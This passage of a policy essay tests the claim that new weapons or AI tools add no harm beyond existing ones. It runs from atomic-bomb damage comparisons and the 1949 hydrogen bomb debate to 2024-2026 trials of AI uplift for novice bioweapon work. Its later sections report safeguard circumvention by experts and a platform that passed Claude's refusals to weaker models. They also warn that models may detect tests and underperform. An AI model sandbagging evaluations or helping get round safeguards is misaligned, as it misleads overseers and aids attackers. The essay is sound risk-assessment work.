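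Seversky was right that construction mattered. Between 2,000 and 3,000 feet from the centre of the Nagasaki explosion, where the buildings were unusually strong, the bomb destroyed or structurally damaged only 9.5% of the floor area in reinforced concrete buildings. Between 4,000 and 5,000 feet, where they were weaker, the figure was 56%. But his comparison with a ten-ton bomb was badly wrong for any city with many brick buildings. The Survey found structural damage to brick buildings at Nagasaki out to an average of 6,000 feet, and calculated that a ten-ton bomb would do the same out to 400 feet, so the atomic bomb damaged 225 times the area. American cities were also crowded. Manhattan had about 145,000 people per square mile during the day, roughly four times the density of Hiroshima.

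Patrick Blackett, a British physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1948, drew a political conclusion from the comparison in *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy*, published the same year. According to The Spectator's review, *Russia and the Bomb* (1948), he spent the first third of the book showing that atomic bombs were "not an altogether different order of weapon" and therefore did not demand drastically new political treatment. The reviewer considered the book essentially a defence of the Soviet position in the United Nations talks on atomic energy.

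Blackett relied heavily on the Survey's data, but Torrey (1949), who had helped write the Survey, thought the data supported quite different conclusions. In *Letters on Blackett's book*, he pointed out that Blackett expected it would take thousands of atomic bombs to decide a war with the Soviet Union, while William Laurence, a New York Times reporter who had won a Pulitzer Prize for his articles on the bomb, expected fifty to be enough.

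The Survey contains evidence for both men. Trains were running through Hiroshima again two days after the bombing. The big factories on the edge of the city, which produced 74% of its industrial output, could have resumed nearly normal production within 30 days. A planner who counted lost production could reasonably conclude that one bomb did not cripple even one city. But converting atomic bombs into tons of ordinary explosive ignores how quickly they do their damage. A thousand bombs at 2,100 tons each equal 2.1 million tons. A country might survive that much ordinary bombing over several years, as its people repair railways and leave the cities, but collapse if it all came in a week.

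Blackett's reputation later improved. The Spectator (1956) recalled that people had taken his book for Russian propaganda, and wrote that time was now on his side. By then he was arguing that a global war was most unlikely because both sides feared retaliation so much. This view is hard to reconcile with treating atomic weapons as equivalent to larger numbers of ordinary bombs, although the weapons of 1956 were far more powerful than those he had written about in 1948.

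### The dead in Tokyo and Hiroshima

The Tokyo fire raid killed about as many people as the Hiroshima bomb, the fact people most often cite to show that the two did equal harm. In *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima* (2014), the historian Alex Wellerstein compares the deaths with the number of people at risk. He puts the Tokyo toll at between 80,000 and a little over 100,000. About 1.5 million people lived in the areas attacked, so at most about 7% of them died. For Hiroshima he gives a toll of 90,000 to 160,000 among about 345,000 people, or 26 to 46%. For Nagasaki the range is 15 to 30%.

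Estimates of Hiroshima's deaths and population vary, but the gap remains even with low figures. The Survey's summary report put the dead at only 60,000 to 70,000 in a city that evacuation had reduced to about 245,000 people, or 24 to 29% of the population. The Survey's table also shows that, although Tokyo was almost four times as crowded as Hiroshima, about a third as many people died there per square mile destroyed.

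Wellerstein then estimated what the Hiroshima bomb would have done to Tokyo. He took a 1940 map of the city's population density, chose two possible aiming points, and applied the death rates that US investigators had recorded at each distance from the explosion in Hiroshima. He estimated that the bomb would have killed 213,000 to 344,000 people if dropped over Honjo, near the centre of the actual fire raid, and 267,000 to 381,000 if dropped over Asakusa, a more crowded district one kilometre away. It would have destroyed about 5 square miles, a third of the area the fires burned, but killed two to four times as many people as the fires did.

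The map probably makes these figures too high, because Tokyo's population fell from around 7 million in 1940 to 5 million by the time of the raid, according to Wellerstein. If every district shrank by the same proportion, the estimates fall to between about 150,000 and 270,000 deaths, which is still well above the toll of the fire raid. Wellerstein also lists factors he could not adjust for, including building types, the time of day, radiation effects and whether a firestorm would have formed.

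Readers of his post raised other objections. One pointed out that people in Tokyo in March wore heavier clothes than people in Hiroshima in August, so fewer would have died of burns. Another asked whether an atomic bomber would have got through Japan's air defences, which were stronger in March than in August. Both points would lower the expected toll of an atomic attack on Tokyo. The second reader also noted that dry air and high winds had made the Tokyo fires unusually destructive. An ordinary fire raid would therefore do less damage, which widens the gap between firebombing and the atomic bomb. Wellerstein also considers Tokyo an exception, and thinks a fire raid on Hiroshima would have killed far fewer people than the atomic bomb did.

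The reader's most important objection was that many people in Hiroshima died because they had never seen an atomic explosion and did not know to take cover after the flash, before the blast arrived. People in Tokyo, by contrast, knew by March 1945 what an air raid was and had some idea of what to do. On this view, part of the difference in death rates came from the bomb's novelty and would shrink as people learned.

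The evidence from Nagasaki partly supports the objection. About 400 people were in tunnel shelters there, and all of those away from the entrances survived, even those almost directly under the explosion. The tunnels could have held about 100,000. But people need a warning to reach a shelter. The Tokyo raid lasted for hours, and the Japanese could hear and track hundreds of bombers from far away. An atomic attack involved a weather plane and then two or three B-29s, which looked like the reconnaissance flights that constantly crossed Japan. To be safe, a city would have had to send everyone to the shelters whenever a single aircraft appeared. So experience could have lowered the death rate, but only if people stopped work several times a week.

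None of this shows that firebombing was acceptable. Wellerstein argues that treating the atomic bombings as a continuation of the fire raids makes the moral question larger, because people then have to ask whether it was right to massacre civilians as a standard method of war, not just whether it was right to do so twice.

### One bomber instead of 220

The Survey compared one atomic bomb with one large raid. In the four-factor formula, this compares harm per success but leaves out how many attacks each weapon makes possible. If each of the 220 bombers needed to match Hiroshima had carried an atomic bomb, the fleet could have attacked 220 cities. In practice, the reduction in planes needed per attack was a little smaller, because atomic raids also used weather and observation planes and would have needed escorts against a well-defended country.

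In August 1945 the United States had plenty of bombers and hardly any atomic bombs, so equating atomic bombing with firebombing fairly described what it could do that month. The comparison became less accurate with every bomb produced. The War Department's *Memorandum for Major General Lauris Norstad* (1945), written seven weeks after Hiroshima, already discussed how large a stockpile the country needed. By 1949 David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, described the stockpile as "substantial and growing". Senator Brien McMahon, who led the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote in the same month that the cost of each bomb had fallen markedly. An air defence that shot down one bomber in ten would have spared a city perhaps a tenth of an ordinary raid, but nine out of ten atomic bombers would have got through. This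 was an early case of a defence failing because each attack had become cheap.

The figure of 120 bombers for Nagasaki reflects the city's hills, which confined the damage to one valley. The Survey estimated that over a large, flat city the same bomb would have damaged about five times the area, equal to 270 bomber loads. Bombs also became more powerful. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York's 1975 history, reports that in November 1952 the United States tested a fission bomb, the same basic type as those of 1945, with the force of 500,000 tons of TNT. This was about 33 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The area destroyed grows more slowly than the energy, roughly as its two-thirds power, so the new bomb could have destroyed about ten times as much of a city, and a comparison that was correct for the Hiroshima bomb would have understated the damage by that factor.

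### The hydrogen bomb debate of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Several American scientists and politicians wanted to respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the super, in which a fission bomb would set off a much larger reaction in deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether one super would be "worth 2, 5, 50 existing weapons", according to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the decision to build the hydrogen bomb.

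The advisers met on October 29 and 30 under Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In the report of the General Advisory Committee (1949), all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the country should never produce the weapon. They considered the objection that the Soviet Union might build one anyway. They replied that if it used the bomb against the United States, reprisals with the large American stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective". The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to give up the hydrogen bomb only if other countries made the same pledge, but they too thought the existing stock was enough for military retaliation.

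The committee argued that a hydrogen bomb was not needed, even though the six members expected it to do far more harm than an atomic bomb. They expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy and damage 20 to 100 times the area, and they called it a possible "weapon of genocide". They thought a country already able to destroy its enemy's cities would gain little from a bigger bomb, while the world would face a much greater danger.

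The Commission gave President Truman an official version of this estimate in November. In Lilienthal (1949), *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, the commissioners compared a programme to build supers with continued work on fission bombs. They accepted as a technical premise that supers might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy in retaliation by 1956. Lilienthal called the difference "not significant".

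Lee DuBridge, a physicist on the advisory committee, explained why a bomb hundreds of times as powerful would add so little in a letter that Galison and Bernstein summarise. By the two-thirds rule, a thousand times the energy destroys only a hundred times the area, and no realistic target was that large, so about thirty atomic bombs could do the job of one super. Each super would use the fissionable material of four atomic bombs. It would also need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and in the time the reactors took to produce it, they could make the material for four more atomic bombs. Building one super therefore meant giving up eight atomic bombs. After adding other costs, DuBridge concluded that a super would be two to three times cheaper than atomic bombs for each square mile destroyed. He was arguing against the super, but his estimate was more favourable to it than the October report,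 in which the committee had been unsure whether it would be cheaper at all.

### The case for building it

McMahon told Truman that the committee was contradicting itself. He asked why it objected to the super in particular if the weapon would accomplish no more than those the country already had, and argued that if it was vastly more destructive, its military value had to be decisive. He calculated that it would take 143 fission bombs to match one super that destroyed 1,000 square miles.

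The committee could have answered that killing more civilians is different from gaining a military advantage. Once a country can destroy every target that matters, a larger bomb adds deaths without adding much to the country's power to win or deter a war. McMahon knew this argument and reported his opponents' view that Moscow covered about 120 square miles and Leningrad about 110, and that hardly any other Soviet city was large enough to justify a super. But he added targets they had left out, such as fleets, groups of airfields and troops in the field. He also noted that a super could miss by ten miles and still serve its purpose, and that an attacker with a few supers could save hundreds of fission bombs for other targets. The whole attack would then take hours or days, a gain in speed that DuBridge's thirty-to-one figure did not account for, and the enemy would have no time to recover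 or strike back.

McMahon also compared Tokyo with Hiroshima, but for the opposite purpose to Blackett's. He saw no moral line between the fire raid that killed 85,000 people and the atomic bomb that killed 65,000, and therefore none between one super and 143 fission bombs. He used the equivalence to remove an objection to building a larger weapon, whereas Blackett's critics had feared it would make people take atomic weapons too lightly.

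The military leaders disagreed with the Commission about costs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) expected that a few hydrogen bombs could replace a larger number of fission bombs, and that very large ones would use ore and factories more efficiently per square mile of damage. They also wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, a judgement that does not depend on the area destroyed. Their chairman, General Omar Bradley, had told the advisory committee that the hydrogen bomb's chief value was psychological, and Gordon Dean, one of the commissioners, thought the Soviet Union might be deterred if it knew that a single American weapon could obliterate Moscow. If governments respond to the most frightening weapon an enemy owns, two arsenals that can do the same damage may not deter them equally. DuBridge doubted this because the American monopoly on atomic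 bombs had not made the Soviet Union give way to American demands.

Neither side had much evidence about how anyone would use the hydrogen bomb. Robert LeBaron, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, supported the bomb but admitted that military analysts had not thought deeply about what it would add to an arsenal of fission bombs.

### The decision and later judgements

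On January 31, 1950, Truman approved the programme after a seven-minute meeting. Galison and Bernstein consider the decision virtually inevitable, given his inclinations, his trust in Secretary of State Dean Acheson and his concern about congressional and public opinion. The decision is therefore weak evidence about whether the estimate for 1956 was sound.

The United States tested the first true hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands on November 1, 1952. It released energy equal to 10 million tons of TNT, roughly 1,000 times the yield of the first atomic bombs, the top of the range the advisers had given. That device used liquid deuterium, but in March 1954 the United States tested a solid-fuel version that engineers could readily adapt for an aircraft. It yielded 15 million tons.

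The 1949 estimate of the super's power proved more accurate than the estimates of the resources needed to build it. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam, two scientists working on the super, found an arrangement in which a small fission explosion could set off a fusion explosion of any size. DuBridge's estimate that a super would mean giving up eight atomic bombs applied to an earlier design that nobody built. The estimate for 1956 used the same early ideas about the super, so it probably understated what the finished weapon could add, much as the Nagasaki figure had understated the plutonium bomb.

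York, a physicist who had directed one of the two US nuclear weapons laboratories, nevertheless concluded in 1975 that the advisory committee had been right. He considered what would have happened if the United States had held back in 1950 while the Soviet Union went ahead. The actual first Soviet test to use fusion came in August 1953, but that bomb was probably less powerful than the American fission bomb, with a yield equal to 500,000 tons of TNT, that the physicist Hans Bethe had proposed as a substitute for the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. York argued that the 1953 test would have started a crash programme in the United States and that this programme would have produced a hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. Even if the Soviet Union had built one a few months earlier, he wrote, the large American stock of fission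 bombs would have kept the country safe.

York considered a longer Soviet delay more likely. The American test of 1952 had shown Soviet scientists that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues about how it worked. Without that test, he thought, they would probably have needed several more years. If so, the American programme brought forward the danger that its supporters used to justify it. A count of the square miles that each American arsenal could destroy would not include this effect.

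York's account of events that never happened depends on his judgement of how quickly each country would have reacted. Galison and Bernstein chose not to pursue what might have happened, but they found serious weaknesses in the committee's reasoning. Its members did not explain why they had supported slow work on the super since 1947 and then rejected it after the Soviet test. Fermi and Rabi considered fission bombs adequate for retaliation, yet their conditional pledge implied that the United States would need a super if the Soviet Union built one.

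York's argument also supports only part of the committee majority's position. In both of his alternative histories, the United States builds the hydrogen bomb within a few years of the Soviet test of 1953. He made a good case that the United States could safely rely on fission bombs while it waited, but the majority thought nobody should ever produce the hydrogen bomb.

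## Who can already do it? Biological knowledge from AI and from the internet

The second premise of the same-harm claim is that the people who could use the new technology can already use the existing tool. Truman's advisers did not have to ask who else would gain the ability to do the harm, because an air force that could drop a hydrogen bomb on a city could already drop atomic bombs on it. The question does arise with chatbots, because anyone with a phone can use one. In biology, the usual argument for the premise is that chatbots only repeat what is online.

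Public information can be hard to find, as OpenAI acknowledged in its safety document for GPT-4. A novice who finds written instructions may fully understand them and still fail to carry them out, because the work takes practice. Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for this kind of know-how, which is hard to write down or teach. Uplift studies have tested novices on both written and laboratory work.

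### What novices can find and understand

The first such studies appeared in early 2024. RAND, an American research organisation, had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability. OpenAI ran a similar test of GPT-4 with 50 biologists and 50 students, and found small gains that were not statistically significant. Both studies tested models that are now more than three years old.

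Models have since become much better at answering biology questions. The best-known measure is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The version that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes has 279 questions, 172 of which include images. An answer counts as correct only if the person or model picks out every true statement from a list, so lucky guesses are rare. Virologists answering questions in their own fields get about 22% right. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of them, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports a score of about 52% for one 2026 model.

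Experts wrote those questions in technical language that a novice would not know how to use. A model's score therefore does not measure how much the model would help someone who cannot describe the problem or recognise a wrong answer.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 57 novices by researchers from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. The novices worked on problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, typically did one longer task each, with or without AI.

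AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, compared with 22.2% for experts. The comparison with experts favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The comparison between novices with and without AI is fairer, although only ten people took that test.

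AI produced no gain on one task, a difficult exercise in virus design. The researchers gave every participant the published paper on which the task was based. Novices with the internet scored 58.2% and those with AI scored 53.4%, a difference well within chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI didn't help because participants only had to read the paper, not find it. If so, the argument that chatbots only repeat what is online was true of this paper, but most novices would have needed help to find it. The researchers also left out part of the task's instructions by mistake, and some models refused to answer, so the result is weak evidence by itself.

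The UK government's AI Security Institute reached a similar result with a task closer to laboratory work. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (uncertainty range 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have.

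So the second premise looks false for written work. Many people can produce a good answer with AI that they could not produce with a search engine in the same time.

### A trial in the laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest trial so far of novices doing physical laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

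The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in four-hour sessions. The staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions. Five tasks together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that researchers use as a harmless stand-in. The judges did not know which group had made each sample.

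Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, according to a trial co-author's account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

The AI group did slightly better on other measures. It had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and 68.8% of its members grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also reached the goal about six days sooner on average, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a model they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the range of uncertainty included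 the possibility of no benefit.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial provides evidence both for and against the second premise. Five of the 76 novices completed the core tasks using only the internet, so the existing tool does work for some people. But the other 71 did not, even with two months of practice and free materials, so it would be wrong to say that anyone could do this work by looking it up. The trial did not find a clear increase in the number of people who could do it with AI.

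The UK AI Security Institute reports more positive results. It found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have access to an AI model, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. The first finding does not show that AI made the difference, because it comes without a success rate for novices who had only the internet. The second could mean that more motivated people both consulted the model more and worked harder. In Active Site's trial, heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells.

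### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

The Active Site result does not prove that chatbots add no risk, though someone who believes that could cite it as proof, because the same numbers could also fit other conclusions.

The completion rates were 4/77, or 5.2%, and 5/76, or 6.6%. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 0.79, which means that the AI group did about a fifth worse. Statisticians estimate how far chance could have moved such a ratio by taking its logarithm, which has a standard error of

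*√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65*

The natural logarithm of 0.79 is −0.24. The range within 1.96 standard errors of that value runs from −1.51 to 1.04, which converts to ratios of 0.22 to 2.83. This is a 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated the range the same way, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true ratio. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62.

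If 66 of 1,000 similar novices completed the core tasks with the internet alone, the narrower range is compatible with anywhere from 16 to 172 of them succeeding with AI. AI could have made novices much less likely to succeed, perhaps by giving them confident but wrong advice, or it could have more than doubled the number who finished. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from how few people in the trial succeeded. Only 4 did with AI and 5 with the internet alone, so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

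The organisers planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI, and 150 participants would have been enough to detect a gap that wide. But fewer people succeeded than expected, and at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they test a cheaper or gentler drug that they hope works about as well as the standard one. No trial can show that two drugs are exactly equal, so before it starts they choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they will treat as unimportant. If the margin is 5 percentage points, the new drug passes only if the confidence interval excludes a loss of 5 points or more. A small trial produces a wide interval and will usually fail, which puts the burden of proof on whoever says the new drug is no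 worse. In an ordinary trial, which looks for a difference, having few patients makes it easier to report that there was none.

When the concern is misuse of a new AI model, "worsening" means that more novices succeed. Active Site designed its trial to look for an advantage and did not set a margin, so the table applies four possible margins to the trial's result. The last two rows use a highest plausible gain of about 7 percentage points, calculated with a standard method for small groups.

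| Largest increase judged unimportant | Highest increase that fits the trial | Does the trial show "no worse than"? |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate doubles | 2.6 times | No |
| Success rate triples | 2.6 times | Yes |
| 5 percentage points | About 7 points | No |
| 10 percentage points | About 7 points | Yes |

Whether AI passes depends on the margin, which is how many additional capable people would be acceptable. Someone has to judge this, because it depends on how many of those people might want to do harm and how much damage each could do, and statistics alone cannot settle it. They have to choose the margin before seeing the result, since otherwise they could pick one that gives the answer they want. Public statements that AI adds no meaningful risk in biology should therefore include a number for "meaningful", but few do.

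The trial still ruled out a gain as large as experts and practised forecasters had predicted, at least for novices using mid-2025 models. They had predicted success rates of 12% with the internet and 27% with AI, a gain of 15 points. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of current risk, which was reasonable given the evidence.

A trial would have to be much larger to support the stronger claim. If about 6% of novices succeed with or without AI, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-percentage-point gain. They would need about 2,200 in each group to have the same chance of ruling out a 2-point gain. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to organise. Using easier tasks might make a trial cheaper, because more people would succeed and each participant would provide more information,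 but the results would be weaker evidence about dangerous tasks.

### A threshold that works the other way round

Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with an unreleased model or a search engine. Specialists scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. Before collecting data, the researchers set a threshold for counting an improvement as "material". It had to be statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and amount to at least 10% of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with AI and when they used AI to revise an earlier one.

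The researchers found no material uplift in biology, where each group had 45 to 49 people. They would have reported the same result if AI had produced a real improvement that was too small or too variable to pass all the tests, because their threshold set how large an improvement had to be to count as material. To show that AI added less than 10% of the scale, they would have had to check that the whole confidence interval lay below that level, as a non-inferiority test does with its margin.

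Their rule can be met, since the model did give material uplift in radiological planning. Amazon then retrained it and updated its filters until it no longer exceeded the threshold. The biology result is hard to reconcile with the gains that Zhang and colleagues found, perhaps because planning an attack demands more than answering separate questions. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

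### Why most of the novices failed

A reanalysis of the Active Site trial by SecureBio and RAND makes it less certain that hands-on skill was the barrier and that no chatbot could get a novice past it, as many readers had concluded. In the reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right components and method before starting any manual work. That choice takes reading and reasoning, so a good model should be able to make it.

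Of the 77 people with AI, 60 asked for materials and 12 succeeded at the task. When the researchers checked the laboratory notebooks, they found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong components in their final attempt and another four had used the wrong method. Of the 29 others, who could have succeeded, 12 did (41%). Conversation records showed that the models had often given incorrect advice. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having asked for the right materials, which suggested that most had failed in the laboratory work, but many had asked for several components, with the right ones among them.

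The 29 may have been more careful than the others, so we can't conclude that 41% of all participants would have succeeded with correct advice. Still, about half of those who asked for materials failed for a reason unrelated to manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and handle badly worded questions better. If they are right, repeating the trial today could well produce a larger effect.

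Another group at SecureBio thinks people exaggerate the skill barrier in general. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with a supervisor and weeks without one, and that learning to follow a procedure reliably takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to different equipment or diagnose an undocumented failure can take years. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, and that high-school students learn laboratory work too.

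Active Site's results fit this view in part. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which was thought to be hard to learn without a teacher. But if basic skill is as common as Jia and colleagues say, the rarity of biological attacks supports David Manheim's point that most people do not want to commit them. Nearly 10,000 people earn doctorates in biology in the United States each year, according to Transformer.

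### Materials, equipment and a long chain of steps

The sceptics' strongest case is that building a biological weapon would be hard even if novices could learn basic laboratory skills. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, accepts that AI helps with research and planning. But making a weapon also requires materials that spoil, equipment that breaks down, and repeated tests that are themselves dangerous. Unlike a legitimate laboratory, a secret one risks discovery each time it asks a technician or colleague for help. Olvera writes that in the past, teams with decades of experience and institutional support have done this work.

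Active Site's trial left most of this out. Its participants worked in a functioning laboratory already stocked with materials, and the researchers split the process into separate tasks that nobody had to combine. Their success rates are therefore higher than those of novices outside the trial would be, whichever tool they used. A chatbot cannot supply equipment, but it may help people plan purchases or make repairs. The trials did not measure that help.

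Olvera also calculates that if a project has seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole project succeeds less than 1% of the time. Raising one step's chance to 90% increases the overall chance to only 1.4%, so a tool that helps with planning alone changes little. This is a good reason not to infer a large increase in risk from a high score on one kind of test.

The same calculation gives a different result if a tool helps a little at every step. Raising the chance of success at each of the seven steps from 50% to 60% raises the overall chance from 0.8% to 2.8%, more than three times as high. The AI group in the Active Site trial was slightly ahead at nearly every step. Small gains in that pattern would add up, but the trial was too small to show that they did. The calculation also assumes that a failure ends the project. With a 50% chance per attempt, someone who can try each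 step twice has a 75% chance at each step and a 13% chance overall. Time, money and secrecy limit how often a real attacker can try again, which is probably why organisation has mattered so much.

Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, also considers chatbots' net effect on current biosecurity risk relatively limited, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. He expects this to change as specialised biology models improve. Olvera's chain and Endy's judgement both concern the size of the added risk. Neither shows that people could do with a search engine what they can do with AI. A sceptic can concede that the second premise is false for planning and still think the added risk is small.

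### Experts, newer models and several tools at once

Nearly all the trials tested novices, who have the most to learn but are the furthest from success. Experts need less help but can make better use of it, because they can ask precise questions and spot bad answers. In 2026 Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates on planning tasks for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though none of the plans was fully workable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* rates Anthropic's expert trials as the most relevant evidence on risk, but notes that they follow no common standard. METR warns that teams of experts in a laboratory would be much harder to study than novices, because it is difficult to recruit them and to define success at something new.

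Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse provides some information on real users. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026) describes five cases that the company found worrying, several of which involved professional researchers. One of these researchers exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, Anthropic's model, while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic's filters kept the researcher from using its more capable models, and the company judged that the weaker ones had given only limited uplift. All the work in these cases might have been legitimate. The users had training and institutional support, which makes them very different from the students in the Active Site trial.

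In another case from the same report, someone combined tools by reaching Claude through a platform that automatically passed any question Claude rejected to other models with weaker safeguards. Most trials test what a person can do with chatbots and a browser, not what happens when a chatbot also operates specialised software that predicts or designs proteins. That software has existed for years, but people without training struggle to use it. Richard Moulange, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Transformer that he expects AI agents to run such tools and explain the results in ordinary language. The chatbot would then complement the existing software by making it useful to more people, an effect that comparing the chatbot with a search engine would not detect.

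Longer projects could change the result in either direction. Novices with AI got further through the steps in eight weeks, so more of them might have finished in a year. But the internet group would also have kept learning, and a six-day head start would matter less.

The age of the evidence is a more certain problem. Four major models came out during the eight-week Active Site trial, and its results appeared six months after it ended. Newer models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that a model might then perform below its ability, so even a large, recent trial could understate how much the model helps real users.

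### Safeguards adopted without proof

In 2024 Anthropic compared people doing basic laboratory procedures with and without Claude and found no sign that the model helped, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). Anthropic later gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4, then the company's new model, scored higher and made fewer serious mistakes than those who used the internet. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials of this kind were extremely small, with as few as eight to ten people.

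Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, including automated systems that scan questions and answers and can block them. The company said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education try to make a weapon, though it did not say that the model could do so. This follows the logic of the non-inferiority margin, since Anthropic treated uncertainty as a reason for protection. Under the rule that Gupta and colleagues used, the same uncertainty would have counted as no material uplift. Two companies with the same data could therefore reach opposite decisions if one requires evidence of safety and the other requires evidence of risk.

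METR gives a practical argument for Anthropic's choice. Filters take months to build, and a good trial takes longer than the few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. If companies wait for proof, the safeguards will arrive late. METR accepts that a company can release a model before a trial ends if it can tighten the safeguards afterwards. This does not apply to a model that people can download and keep.

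A safeguard that stops an attacker may also stop a vaccine researcher. In one of the September 2026 cases, Anthropic's filter blocked a grant application for work on a virus that the company said could have legitimate uses. According to Exame's *Claude diz ter barrado cientistas que usavam IA em pesquisas* (2026), Anthropic also restricted the protein-design abilities of its Claude Fable 5 model after the model designed proteins that attached to 14 of 15 laboratory targets. Designing such proteins is useful in medicine, and Anthropic based the restriction on the model's abilities, without a trial showing that they would help an attacker.

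It is not clear how well the safeguards work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past them. The UK AI Security Institute found ways around the protections of every system it tested, but this took an expert 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Seven hours of expert work will not stop a determined specialist, but it could stop many novices, the group whose uplift most concerned the companies.

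Companies still tell critics that their models' answers reflect public information, as Google and OpenAI told the New York Times. This is hard to reconcile with the filters, because blocking a chatbot's answers would protect nobody if a novice could get equally good help from a search engine. The companies' argument is more convincing when the person asking is a specialist. The New York Times got its transcripts from scientists, who knew what to ask and could probably have found much of the material themselves, so the transcripts are weak evidence of what a novice would have learned. To make the argument convincing for novices, a company would have to give them the same goal and a search engine, and report how many reached it.

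## Would attackers have used another tool anyway? Evidence on substitution

Someone who could do harm with an existing tool may never do it, because the tool is slow, unfamiliar or unpleasant to use. The third premise of the same-harm claim is that people who use the new tool would otherwise have used the old one. Nobody can observe what an attacker would have done without the weapon he chose, so most of the evidence comes from cases where a tool became harder to get or use and researchers measured what happened next. Applying this evidence to new tools assumes that adding a tool has roughly the opposite effect of removing one.

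Substitution can be full, as in the earlier example of the library instructions, or partial, when only some of the people who attack with the new tool would otherwise have used the old one. With no substitution, every attack with the new tool is an extra attack. The added harm also depends on how deadly the old tool is:

*added harm = attacks with the new tool × (harm per new attack − share who would have used the old tool × harm per old attack)*

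Suppose people carry out 100 attacks a year with a new tool, and each attack kills one person on average. The table shows how many deaths the new tool adds.

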